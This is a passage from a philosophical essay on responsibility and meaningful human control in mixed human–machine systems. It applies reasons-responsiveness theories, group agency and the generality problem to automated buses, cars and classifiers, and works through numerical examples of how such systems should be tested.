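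List thinks that some companies already meet the first condition. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and we can put an argument to them and get a justification or a change of policy in return. Pettit calls such organisations "conversable". Even if a company can do this only because its employees can, List thinks what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to the argument, however its staff and procedures bring this about. That seems right as long as the ethics committee has some influence. If its advice never changes anything, the company isn't responding to its critics, even though they have someone to talk to.

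List would let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible. He proposes much the same for autonomous AI, except that its owners or other legal representatives could take on the responsibility instead. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only if there is a separate justification for holding the group responsible.

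Most systems that worry people who write about meaningful human control combine people and machines. List largely sets such mixtures aside, but they raise a problem for his comparison of group agents with AI. He points out that people make up a group agent but only design and switch on an AI. Maria is part of the bus company, while the engineer who wrote the alarm software may be connected with the company only as a designer. Philosophers have started to discuss mixed systems directly. At a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

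Kropp and Renner (2026) approach mixed systems from sociology and child psychiatry in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Their example is Noah, a boy whose careful hand-washing during the pandemic has turned into a compulsion. They constructed his case from their observations in two research projects. Noah tries out a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when he seems stressed, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

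Kropp and Renner call what happens next "co-agency". The wristband affects what Noah does, Noah's reactions may affect how the wristband adjusts its thresholds, and his family learns from the signals which situations upset him. They might then start to avoid those situations, which his therapists would regard as a setback because avoidance would feed his fear. Nobody would have chosen this result, and the wristband alone wouldn't have produced it. Kropp and Renner conclude that we can't assign responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises only in the relations between them.

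This explains convincingly how the result comes about, but it is less convincing about responsibility. A drowning may depend on a swimmer, a current and an absent lifeguard, and we can still ask what the lifeguard ought to have done. Kropp and Renner recognise the danger that therapists, technicians and families will each assume that someone else is responsible. They also say that people can deliberately change technology, which can't change itself, and that some human organisation has to authorise its use. Their guidelines are therefore addressed to people. For example, therapists should remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data, and designers should keep the system open to revision.

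Co-agency is also much more common than group agency. List distinguishes group agents from people who merely do something together, such as carrying a sofa. Noah and his wristband jointly produce his behaviour, but they don't form a third agent with its own view of how often he should wash his hands.

### A hospital department and a stretch of road

The department that treats Noah is a better candidate. It has aims, keeps records of its patients, and acts on both through its staff. Suppose his father complains that the wristband is making Noah avoid school. The staff can discuss the complaint, compare Noah's data with other patients', decide that the signal comes too often, and change the instructions for every family. The new policy will remain after the therapist who suggested it has left. In Hess's terms, the staff are able and disposed to coordinate their work according to a point of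 view that doesn't belong to any one of them. The wristband supplies some of the facts that inform this point of view.

The department's boundaries are harder to identify. Hess counts people as members if their actions consistently shape the collective's point of view and are shaped by it, whatever their job titles. She accepts that this leaves some cases unclear, such as temporary workers in a company and students in a university. A technician at the wristband's manufacturer who regularly adjusts its thresholds at the therapists' request might qualify, but someone who only sold the hospital the wristbands probably wouldn't. Noah's family has its own aims, which may conflict with the department's, so it is better seen as working with the department than as part of it.

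A stretch of road traffic, by contrast, is not a group agent. The drivers on the highway at Williston were all going somewhere, and the road had rules, but nothing combined the drivers' separate aims into a common one. Nobody could put an argument to the traffic itself. Anyone who wanted to change its behaviour had to address a particular agent within it or responsible for it, as the NTSB did when it made recommendations to car manufacturers. List's pedestrians are not a group agent for much the same reason.

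Cities can make traffic respond better to reasons without making it any more of an agent. A separate lane for automated cars protects cyclists, but the cars and cyclists still have no shared beliefs or goals. The 2018 theory can therefore apply to many systems that the fourth view does not cover. It would be a mistake to use Hess's argument to blame everything that a designer finds it useful to treat as a single system.

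Fleets of driverless buses fall somewhere between the department and the road. Suppose the buses report ice to a central program, which works out new routes and sends the buses along them. The program represents the roads, has the goal of keeping to the timetable safely, and acts on both. That may be enough to make the fleet an agent in List's undemanding sense, which even a thermostat arguably satisfies. But if residents complain that the new routes always cut off the same poor district when it snows, the program may have no way to consider whether that is fair. The company's planners can consider it and change the program, so the fleet and planners together are more like the hospital department. The planners may matter here mainly because they are the only ones at this company who can take up a moral complaint, and less because they are human. A future program might be able to do so too,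 and List sees no reason in principle why it couldn't.

### Blaming the company and its staff

Many people suspect that blaming a company lets its managers off. The *Herald* had sailed with its bow doors open. Its operator's captains had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had refused. If we conclude that the company was sloppy, those managers may escape blame for that decision. The worry is greater when software is involved, because each manager can then blame both the company and the algorithm.

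Hess and List both reply that the company and its members can be responsible together. Hess thinks her theory makes more individuals answerable, because it draws attention to the many ways people of all ranks help form a company's commitments. List thinks members can answer for what a group does when they knowingly carry it out, authorise it, or design the organisation that does it. He applies the same test to people who operate, approve or design AI systems. On his account, the Maria who had four seconds and no picture has little to answer for, since she didn't know what she was doing. The manager who removed the picture to save money may have a lot to answer for, depending on what he knew about the alarms.

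The reply works because blaming the company doesn't reduce the blame the manager deserves. Two people who carry out a robbery together don't each deserve half as much blame as someone who robs alone. But courts and regulators may still not pursue both the company and the manager. It may be easier to fine a company than to work out which of its managers knew what, and the company may pass the cost on to its customers. List reports a suggestion to address this by barring individuals found guilty of bad conduct from practising their profession. He also mentions penalties that affect a company's permission to operate. For example, Maria's employer could be barred from running buses until it showed how its staff's warnings reached the people who design the screens. That penalty would at least address the fault that killed the man.

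## What counts as the same mechanism when machines are part of it

After the man's death, Maria's employer could point out that its operators and buses together stop for people nearly every time. Maria could answer that an operator with four seconds and no picture hardly ever stops for them. Both claims could be true because they are about different mechanisms.

Fischer and Ravizza test a mechanism by holding it fixed and varying the reasons, so the result depends on what we hold fixed. The choice is fairly easy for the treasurer who stole from the charity, since we keep her deliberation and leave out the neurosurgeon's device. When a car is part of the process, we also have to decide whether to keep the driver's state of mind, the software version, the road and the traffic rules.

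### A hundred lorries

Much can depend on this. Suppose Nadia makes 100 trips in a partly automated car, and on every trip a lorry crosses the road in front of her. On 90 trips she is attentive and stops. On the other 10 she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake, and the car doesn't brake either because it can't detect crossing lorries. One of those 10 crashes kills the lorry driver.

| What we hold fixed | Trips | Stops |
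|---|---|---|
| Driver plus car | 100 | 90 |
| Attentive driver plus car | 90 | 90 |
| Inattentive driver plus automation | 10 | 0 |

If the mechanism behind the fatal crash was "driver plus car", it responded to crossing lorries nine times out of ten, and Nadia seems to have had control. If it was "inattentive driver plus automation", it never responded, and she seems to have an excuse under the theory. We could still blame her for picking up the phone, but we would then be blaming her for an earlier choice and conceding that she had no control when the car hit the lorry.

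The narrow description builds the failure into the mechanism, since a driver who isn't looking, in a car that can't detect lorries, won't stop for one. If we always described mechanisms this narrowly, everyone who ignored a reason would have an excuse, because whatever made them ignore it would still be present in the test. Under the broad description, the car gets credit for Nadia's work, so the combination looks fairly safe even though the automation is useless against lorries, much as it was at Williston. More trips would improve the statistics, but we would still have to decide which row of the table to use.

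### Mechanisms as ways of acting

Fischer takes a mechanism to be roughly a way of acting, and he assumes that we have intuitions about at least the clear cases of same and different mechanisms. For example, ordinary deliberation is clearly a different way of reaching a decision from having a neurosurgeon stimulate one's brain. In their 1998 book, he and Ravizza presuppose that each act has one intuitively natural mechanism.

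The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of recent compatibilist theories, says that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled basis for telling mechanisms apart, and it lists Gary Watson and Michael McKenna among those who have disputed their account of responsiveness. One dispute concerns Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu. Suppose Brown would turn the drug down only if a very strong reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus". Fischer and Ravizza say a different mechanism would then be operating. McKenna asks why we shouldn't say that the same mechanism is operating but responds only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can't easily accept this, because they hold that a mechanism that reacts to one reason can react to any.

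Their treatment of Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave home only for a fire, makes the difficulty worse. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) say that Fred's mechanism could have responded even to his daughter's wedding. They consider him responsible for staying at home, though probably not blameworthy, because his urges are strong but not irresistible. But a fire would presumably give Fred more energy and focus too. If this means a new mechanism for Brown, it should mean one for Fred, and then his response to a fire is not evidence of whether he could have gone to the wedding. They could reply that Fred's fear of fire outweighs his fear of going out, without changing the mechanism. Perhaps it does, but it is hard to believe that we could tell by intuition alone whether the fire changes his mechanism or only outweighs his fear.

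Nadia's case has the same problem. Suppose a passenger's scream would have made her look up and brake. We could say the inattentive mechanism responds to screams, or that a scream replaces it with an attentive one.

McKenna's later argument fits cars even better. Hu (2020) reports in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* that McKenna imagines a camera with a separate subsystem for each kind of light. If we hold fixed only the subsystem now in use, the camera can't adjust to changes in the light. If we also hold the others fixed, we soon have the whole camera, and distinguishing the camera from its mechanism is no longer useful. A car with one mode for motorways and another for towns is built much like this, and its driver is arguably one more subsystem.

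McKenna therefore prefers a theory about agents, and so does Carl Ginet. Ginet would test the agent as he actually was, much as we imagined Zappa without Garcia. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) calls this a very nice suggestion but worries that the problem will return, because we would need to know what to include in the agent "as he actually was". He seems to be right. Nadia as she actually was had a phone in her hand, but she also had good eyesight and a working foot, and Ginet's phrase doesn't settle which of these to include.

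Ishtiyaque Haji has offered a more definite rule. According to the encyclopedia, he holds fixed the agent's evaluative scheme, the desire that leads to the action, and whatever gives that desire its strength. His rule would explain why a severe addict and an occasional user act from different mechanisms, and Fischer and Ravizza could adopt it. But it was made for people, and the nearest equivalent in a car would be the goals and priorities in its software. Holding those fixed doesn't settle whether the car's cameras can detect a lorry.

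### Routines that never run

Fischer and Ravizza do offer some guidance about the world outside the agent. They think we should treat the path from a bodily movement to its effects in the same way as the path inside the person that leads to the movement. In their example, John sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save her, and doesn't bother. In one version, the water is full of sharks that would have eaten him. In the other, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them only if John jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza say John is responsible for the child's not being saved only in the second version. We hold the sharks in the water fixed because they are part of the actual conditions, but we leave out the release of the penned sharks because it never happens.

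Fischer reports that Ginet sees no difference between the two cases, because John couldn't have saved the child in either. Fischer answers that anyone who blames people in Frankfurt's cases has already agreed to ignore things that never happen, and that it would be inconsistent to ignore them inside the body but not outside it.

Suppose a driver sees a lorry and deliberately doesn't brake. In one car, the brakes have already failed. In another, they work, but a software bug would disable them as soon as anyone pressed the pedal. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, only the second driver is responsible for the car's not stopping. But the bug was in the car all along, like the sharks in the water, although it would have acted only if the driver had braked, like the sharks in the pen. Most of the code in a car is idle at any given moment, so anyone who includes the car in the mechanism has to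 decide whether idle code is part of the mechanism too.

### Nozick's grandmother

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed Nozick's conditionals, but the problem remains. Nozick noticed that we can't just ask what someone would have believed if the facts had been different; we also have to hold something fixed. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was well, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet she surely knows that he is well, since she can see him. Nozick therefore holds her method fixed. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed.

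"Looking at him" seems the natural method here, but there are others, such as "looking at him from across a dark room" or "believing whatever suggests that he is well". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the test to weapons, with a soldier using a "mechanism, system, or method M" to find out whether children are present. They don't say which features of M have to stay the same.

Philosophers of knowledge call this the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable kind of process. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that she is looking at a computer. The process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as vision in good conditions, or as vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and vision in good conditions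 is more so. If the last description covers only this one belief, and the belief is true, then the process it describes is right every time. PhilArchive's version of the entry adds that it is still unclear whether any proposed solution works.

In 1998 Conee and Feldman set conditions for a solution, one of which is that it must be principled. Choosing a process case by case to get the verdict we already wanted doesn't meet this condition. After Nadia's crash, lawyers would be tempted to do the same. The manufacturer's lawyer would talk about drivers and cars in general, while Nadia's would talk about inattentive drivers whom the car failed to protect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that in practice people may have to decide how much reliability is enough. But a threshold of, say, 85% wouldn't settle the dispute, because "driver plus car" would pass and "inattentive driver plus automation"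 would fail.

### Updates, retraining, new staff and new rules

Suppose the manufacturer updates Nadia's car overnight so that it stops for 80% of crossing lorries when she isn't looking. She learns to trust it and starts looking at her phone on 50 trips out of 100. She stops the car on the 50 trips when she is attentive, and the car stops itself on 40 of the others. "Driver plus car" still stops on 90 trips out of 100, but the car now makes 40 of the stops that Nadia used to make herself.

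This no longer seems to be the same mechanism. But not every update creates a new one, since some only change the colours on the map. Perhaps we can't say whether a mechanism is the same until we know which reasons we are asking about. The update gave Nadia's car a new mechanism for responding to lorries but may have left it with the old one for staying in its lane. Similarly, someone with new glasses responds differently to road signs but not to insults.

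Retraining can change how a program works while leaving its name, purpose and most of its code alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. If engineers retrained it on pictures of both animals in varied scenery, it might get the same score on the old pictures by using features of the animals instead. Its method would be new, and a picture of a husky in snow would reveal the difference. Testers should therefore be careful about applying old results to a retrained system. But they can't count every internal change as a new mechanism, because a system that learns constantly, such as Matthias's lift, would then never build up a track record.

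When Maria goes home and Karl takes over, the buses, the console and the instructions stay the same. If the two have similar training, the company can reasonably treat their results as evidence about one system. But ownership doesn't pass from Maria to Karl. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a kind of mechanism their own partly by coming to see, on good evidence, that the choices they make through it affect the world. Karl has to learn this about the console for himself. Nadia may have to learn it again about her car after the update. She had accepted a car that didn't respond to crossing lorries, and if nobody told her about the change, it is doubtful whether her acceptance covers a car that brakes hard for them.

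A new rule is harder to classify. Suppose the company tells its operators to press "stop" whenever they are unsure. This gives Karl a new reason, which he can respond to as he would to a new speed limit, without a new way of deliberating. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count rules as part of the system, so on their view the system has changed. If the engineers then program the buses to stop by themselves after four seconds without an answer, the rule can take effect without anyone deliberating, and the mechanism has changed whether it consists of Karl's deliberation alone or the whole system.

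A mechanism can also change mid-trip. When Nadia switches on the automatic steering, the software stays the same, but a routine that was idle takes over the steering from her. Since Fischer and Ravizza care about what actually produces the behaviour, they should probably say that a new mechanism now steers the car. The most dangerous case may be when the automation has switched itself off and Nadia hasn't noticed. Then nothing is steering, although "driver plus car" still sounds like something that steers.

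### A chip against weakness of will

A responsive mechanism might not give a person control, even if everyone agreed about where the mechanism begins and ends. Ovenden (2018) offers a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*. (Akrasia is weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement.) Ovenden argues that someone can act intentionally, through a reasons-responsive process for which they have taken responsibility, and still not guide what they do.

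Suppose Tom often drinks more than he thinks he should, so he has a chip put in his brain that detects what he judges best and makes him do it whenever his will is about to fail. He understands how the chip works and accepts praise or blame for the results. At a party he judges that he should go home, reaches for another glass anyway, and then finds himself putting it down and looking for his coat. If a friend had needed his company, he would have judged it best to stay, and the chip would have kept him there. So the process responds to reasons, and Tom has made it his own. But he was giving in when the chip took over, and it seems wrong to say that he guided his hand.

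One could answer that Tom guided his action in advance, when he chose the chip. This answer should appeal to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who think that people can control what happens long after they have acted. But Ovenden assumes that guidance control means actually guiding an action, and choosing a device that will act later is at least not the ordinary way to guide one. The example also brings back the question of boundaries, because Tom's will responds badly to his judgement if the mechanism excludes the chip and very well if it includes it. Fischer and Ravizza could deny that the mechanism with the chip is really Tom's own, but then they would need a stricter account of ownership.

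Nadia's updated car resembles Tom's chip. When the car brakes for a lorry while she is reading a message, she and the car together have responded to the lorry, but she didn't guide the stop, even if she bought the car for that purpose.

Other devices leave the guiding to the person. Hall, Johansson and de Léon (2013), in *Recomposing the Will*, suggest using sensors and computers to support people's self-control. A bracelet that told Tom he was on his third glass would help him to act on his judgement, but he would still have to put the glass down. A chime that sounded whenever Nadia looked away from the road would do the same for her. The automatic brake may well save more lives than the chime, but if we measure only how well the driver and device together respond to reasons, we will miss whether the device helps the driver to stop or brakes for her.

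### Where to draw the boundary

A natural rule is to sort mechanisms by what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers of science use "mechanism" for a structure whose parts, through their organisation and activities, explain what the whole can do. We would start with an ability, such as stopping for obstacles, and include whatever parts help to produce it. Replacing a worn brake pad or a retiring operator needn't create a new mechanism. This suits the fourth view, on which a company can keep its own point of view while its staff come and go. But Nadia's car and driver did the same job equally well before and after the update, so the rule also has to consider how the parts do the job.

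The first view is about how a particular action came about, so it needs a rule closer to causal contribution, on which the mechanism is whatever actually helped to produce the behaviour. This rule excludes idle code, but it includes too much else, such as other drivers. Carolina Sartorio's theory, which uses only actual causes, may be the most promising basis for such a rule. Hu explains that Sartorio counts the absence of a reason as a possible cause. Someone who takes a drug freely does so partly because nobody is offering him £500 to stop, whereas an addict would take it anyway. Similarly, an attentive Nadia drives on partly because there is no lorry in the way, while a distracted Nadia would drive on regardless.

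This seems to give the right answers without holding any mechanism fixed. Hu objects that there are far too many absences, since Nadia also drives on because no aliens have attacked. Another problem is that to find out whether the absence of a lorry makes a difference to Nadia, we would normally ask what she would do if there were one, and to answer that we have to decide whether she is still looking at her phone.

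Designers might prefer to count whatever somebody can change as part of the mechanism, but this is a poor rule for blame. It fits the second view, on which the point of finding a failure is to correct it, and it would include the screen, the bus lane and the company's rules but not the weather. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves stress that Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about what the processes behind an action are like, not which circumstances or motives the agent can manipulate. The treasurer's greed is part of how she decided to steal, even if she can't make herself less greedy. And a hacker who could have changed Nadia's software but never touched it played no part in the crash.

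The remaining rule is to let the purpose of the inquiry decide. Hu cites David Lewis, who thought that when we say someone can do something, we mean that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context settles which facts. In one sense, Chuang can play the piano if he has the skill, but in another he also needs a piano. So an insurer could sensibly use 90 stops in 100 to set Nadia's premium, while an engineer deciding whether the automation is safe without an attentive driver should use 0 in 10. The danger, as Conee and Feldman pointed out, is that people will choose whichever purpose gives the verdict they want. To prevent this, they would have to agree on what to hold fixed before they knew whom it would help.

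This rule suits the third view best, because that view has one purpose, to judge a person fairly. In the theory of knowledge, *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) similarly proposes to pick out kinds of process by their role in the believer's life. To judge Nadia fairly, we should hold fixed what she had to work with, including a car that couldn't detect lorries, but not her inattention, since she could have put the phone down. The relevant row of the table is then the middle one, 90 stops in 90 trips, and she is to blame. The rule still excuses Maria, since her four seconds and her missing picture were also things she had to work with.

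Most people would give these verdicts. But under the rule they depend on what Nadia and Maria could have done at the time, and Fischer turned to mechanisms partly so that his theory wouldn't have to depend on what a person could have done.

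## Testing whether a whole system responds to reasons

Even if everyone agrees on which people and devices make up a bus company's system, and on what to hold fixed when testing it, they still have to decide how well the system must respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza set a standard for single people, but part of it is so low that hardly anyone would accept it for a bus.

### The standard for one person

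Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to be regularly receptive to reasons and at least weakly reactive to them. As Todd and Tognazzini set out the definitions, a kind of mechanism is regularly receptive if and only if:

1. there are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises that reason; and
2. these scenarios form an understandable pattern.

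A kind of mechanism is weakly reactive if and only if there is at least one possible scenario in which the first condition holds and the agent chooses and does otherwise for that reason. The reason needn't be a moral one.

Both requirements concern the possible scenarios in which the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. Regular receptivity requires the scenarios in which the agent recognises that reason to form an understandable pattern. Weak reactivity requires only that, in at least one of these scenarios, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it.

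Requiring a pattern rules out some odd cases. Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Todd and Tognazzini say that unless she could make sense of this, we should conclude that she isn't responsible even for buying the $50 ticket. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing her afterwards. She must be disposed to give an explanation that makes her answers understandable, even if she doesn't have one ready.

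They require no such pattern in reactivity because they think that acting on one reason is enough to show a general ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Suppose the woman knows that $1,000 is more than she can afford and pays it anyway, but would have walked away at $5 million. On their view, this shows that she can act on the reasons she recognises, so she could have walked away at $1,000 too. Many philosophers reject this claim, and Fischer has since argued that the main parts of the theory could be kept without it.

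It makes sense to set a low standard for control, because if people had control only when they acted on most of the reasons they recognised, a habitual liar could excuse himself by pointing out how seldom he acts on his reasons to be honest.

### From reasons to Nozick's conditionals

For systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Nozick's theory of knowledge instead of these definitions. The theory is an attempt to explain what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge. In one of their examples, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win. While you are in the kitchen making coffee, rain stops the match and the BBC starts to show last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match in the replay, and switch off. Later the rain stops and Federer wins. Your belief that he was this year's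 champion was true and you had good grounds for it, but it wasn't knowledge.

Nozick holds that a person knows that something is the case if and only if:

1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. if it were not true, the person would not believe it; and
4. if it were true, the person would believe it.

Your belief fails the third condition, because you would still have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. The fourth condition adds to the first two because it also covers slightly different situations in which the belief would be true, for example if Federer had won with a different shot.

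Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two conditions to a soldier who relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. If there were no children, the system should not indicate any, and if there were, it should. "Dual tracking" is their term for this requirement combined with the requirement that the system follow the relevant human moral reasons.

Dual tracking resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement but leaves out two things. It separates facts from reasons, whereas Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising a reason from acting on it. Suppose a weapon detects the children and passes the information to a commander, who orders it to hold fire, but a faulty switch makes it fire anyway. A second weapon fires because it never detected the children. Both weapons fail to track the commander's reasons, but the first system recognised the reason and couldn't act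 on it, like the agoraphobic, whereas the second never recognised it.

Philosophers usually take a conditional like Nozick's to be about the situations most similar to the actual one. That makes it stricter than weak reactivity in one way, since the system would have to behave differently, not merely be able to. But it covers fewer situations. A drone that would detect children at this target, in this light, might pass even if it couldn't detect them at dusk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more than this, because they ask for a sufficient number of successes and, in one example, for success in "a great variety of possible worlds". But they drop the requirement that the successes and failures form an understandable pattern.

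### Why 56% can mean two different things

We can restore the distinction between recognising and acting by testing each stage separately. Suppose a bus company lays a dummy in the road 1,000 times. Each time, the bus should alert Karl, the operator, and he should order it to stop. We can count the system as recognising the reason to stop when Karl understands the alert. To keep the numbers simple, suppose he always orders a stop when he understands.

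| Stage | Success rate at this stage | Tests that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches Karl | 60% | 600 |
| Karl understands it | 95% | 570 |
| The bus obeys his order | 99% | 564 |

The system's receptivity is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. Its reactivity is 99%, and it stops in about 56% of the tests overall.

Suppose a rival company's alerts reach the operator 99% of the time and its operators also understand 95% of them, but its buses carry out only 60% of the orders. These buses also stop in 56% of the tests, although the system's receptivity is 94%. Karl's company needs a better radio link, while the rival needs better brakes. The difference may also matter if someone dies. Karl will usually have known nothing about the person in the road, whereas the rival's operators will have pressed the button and seen the bus keep going. Neither operator is to blame, but the rival's managers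 can hardly say they had no warning, because their staff see the buses fail to carry out four orders in ten.

Both companies pass the test of weak reactivity, but so would a company whose buses responded to one order in 1,000. It is hard to believe that a bus able to brake in one situation can brake in any other, since brakes that work on a dry road may fail on ice. The case of the habitual liar doesn't justify such a low standard for buses either. He could have told the truth, so we can blame him for his lies and still hold that he was in control. Nobody can blame a bus for the 999 orders it failed to carry out, and the company needs to know about those failures.

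A system therefore needs a minimum rate for reactivity as well as for receptivity. However, a bus that stopped at every alarm would stop for everyone it detected without tracking people, since it would also stop for every plastic bag. Nozick's third condition rules out such a bus, and a tester can apply it by also counting how often the bus stops when nobody is there.

Suppose a company's buses get 10,000 alarms a year, 10 caused by people and the rest by bags. If the buses stop for 99% of the people and 1% of the bags, they will make about 10 necessary stops and 100 needless ones. Each needless stop may throw standing passengers to the floor. The company could make the buses less ready to stop, but then they would fail to stop for more people. How many needless stops are acceptable depends on how badly passengers are hurt when they fall, and the company could reduce those injuries by making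 everyone sit down.

The acceptable error rate varies from system to system. An alert on a bus that fails 40% of the time would be intolerable as the only protection, but less worrying if the bus also had an automatic brake that didn't depend on the same sensors. For any system, people will need to set at least one threshold for missed reasons and another for false alarms.

### Tony's blind spot

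A system can respond well to reasons on average and still fail seriously in a particular case. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and he recognises the same kind of reason for everyone else except you. Inexplicably, he can't see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he couldn't recognise. But his mechanism recognises many reasons, some of them moral, and he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. The mechanism therefore seems to be moderately responsive to reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he controlled the slap.

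Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern isn't understandable, so his mechanism isn't regularly receptive. But then he would also have lacked control when he slapped Jessica, even though he knew that her pain mattered. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory gets one of the two slaps wrong however we classify the pattern.

The same thing can happen to a bus. Suppose the company's buses detect 995 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and the five they miss are all in wheelchairs. One of the buses then hits a man in a wheelchair. The 99.5% detection rate is almost no evidence of whether the system could have responded to him. But the system is not entirely out of control. If an operator deliberately sent a bus into someone on foot whom it had detected, its failure to detect people in wheelchairs would be no excuse. It seems better to ask whether the system could respond to the reason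 at hand than to give the whole system one verdict.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to repair the theory. Fischer and Ravizza could hold that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, but then nobody could have a blind spot. A weaker claim is that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This is quite plausible for people. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims not to see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect he is being obstinate. Todd and Tognazzini reply that Tony could instead be blind to everyone's pain while recognising every other type of reason. The claim is even less convincing for machines. A program that has learned from pictures of people on foot may not detect someone in a wheelchair,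 even though both give it the same reason to brake.

Their preferred repair adds the condition that there is a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you but meets it when he slaps Jessica. For a system, though, one possible scenario is again too few. The bus meets the condition if it would have detected the man had he come from the left, even if it misses four out of five wheelchair users. Testers would need to know how often the bus detects the kind of person it actually hit.

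They would also need enough tests. A bus that misses one wheelchair user in five still has about a one-in-three chance of detecting five in a row, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. It takes 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Anyone can also define a kind so narrowly that it includes only the man who died, much as Nadia's lawyer could describe her mechanism so narrowly that it was bound to fail. The company can't test every possible group. But people in wheelchairs cross roads every day and look different to a camera from people on foot, so the company would have no excuse for leaving them out.

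### Wolves and huskies

Tony fails to respond to one person's pain. A system can also respond correctly nearly every time but to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with the wolf and husky classifier, which they take from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin on explaining what classifiers do. To find out whether such a program follows the animal or the snow, we have to vary them separately:

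| Picture | A program that follows the animal | A program that follows the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

If 98 of 100 test pictures show wolves in snow or huskies on grass, a program that labels every picture with snow as a wolf and every other picture as a husky gets at least 98 right. More pictures of the same kind would make that score more precise but wouldn't reveal the mistake, whereas a few pictures of huskies in snow would. Similarly, if a bus company tests its buses only on employees in yellow vests, it may not learn whether they stop for people without vests.

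The snow example also shows that an understandable pattern is not enough. The program's mistakes make sense once we know about the snow, unlike the ticket buyer's answers about $5 million and $6 million. If a person made such mistakes, an interview like the one Fischer and Ravizza imagine might reveal what she had in mind. Engineers can't simply trust a machine's account of itself, so they have to change one feature of the scene at a time and see what happens.

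### Degrees of responsiveness

These rates suggest that responsiveness comes in degrees, and some philosophers think the same is true of individual people. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, observe that theories of responsibility have focused on the minimum needed to be responsible, although we often hold people more or less responsible. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory so that how responsible someone is depends on how able she is to recognise and react to reasons. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, makes a similar proposal about freedom, starting from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it.

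Coates and Swenson measure this ability by comparing possible situations. Roughly, the smaller the change needed for someone to have recognised a reason and acted on it, the more responsive she was. Someone who stayed at home but would have gone out if a friend had telephoned was more responsive than someone who would have gone out only if the house had been on fire.

Coates and Swenson's measure can apply to one failure on one evening, whereas a success rate like Karl's 56% describes how his company's system handles people in the road in general. The alert might have reached Karl if the bus had been ten metres further on, or the bus might have had no sensor that could have detected the man. The system came much closer to responding in the first case, even if its success rate over the year was the same in both.

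But this measure doesn't transfer easily from persons to systems. The more easily a person could have done the right thing, the more we blame her for not doing it. Greater responsiveness in a system makes a bus safer, but it makes Karl more to blame only if it gave him a better chance to stop the bus. How close the system came to responding may have had nothing to do with what Karl could do. If we judged systems as we judge persons, we would wrongly blame him more when a very good system failed than when a very bad one did.

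### When reasons don't settle the matter

So far there has always been something the system clearly ought to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the reasons in a situation often don't settle this. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better for this person, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the question, but often it wouldn't.

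This isn't just because the careers are hard to measure. There is no unit of justice, Kozlovski says, but we can still tell that an immigration policy that turns people away because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. In the cases that interest him, the comparison itself doesn't identify a best option, and no amount of information or computing power will help. He imagines an officer dealing with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages, and thinks it would be absurd to calculate the ideal punishment by assigning numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation.

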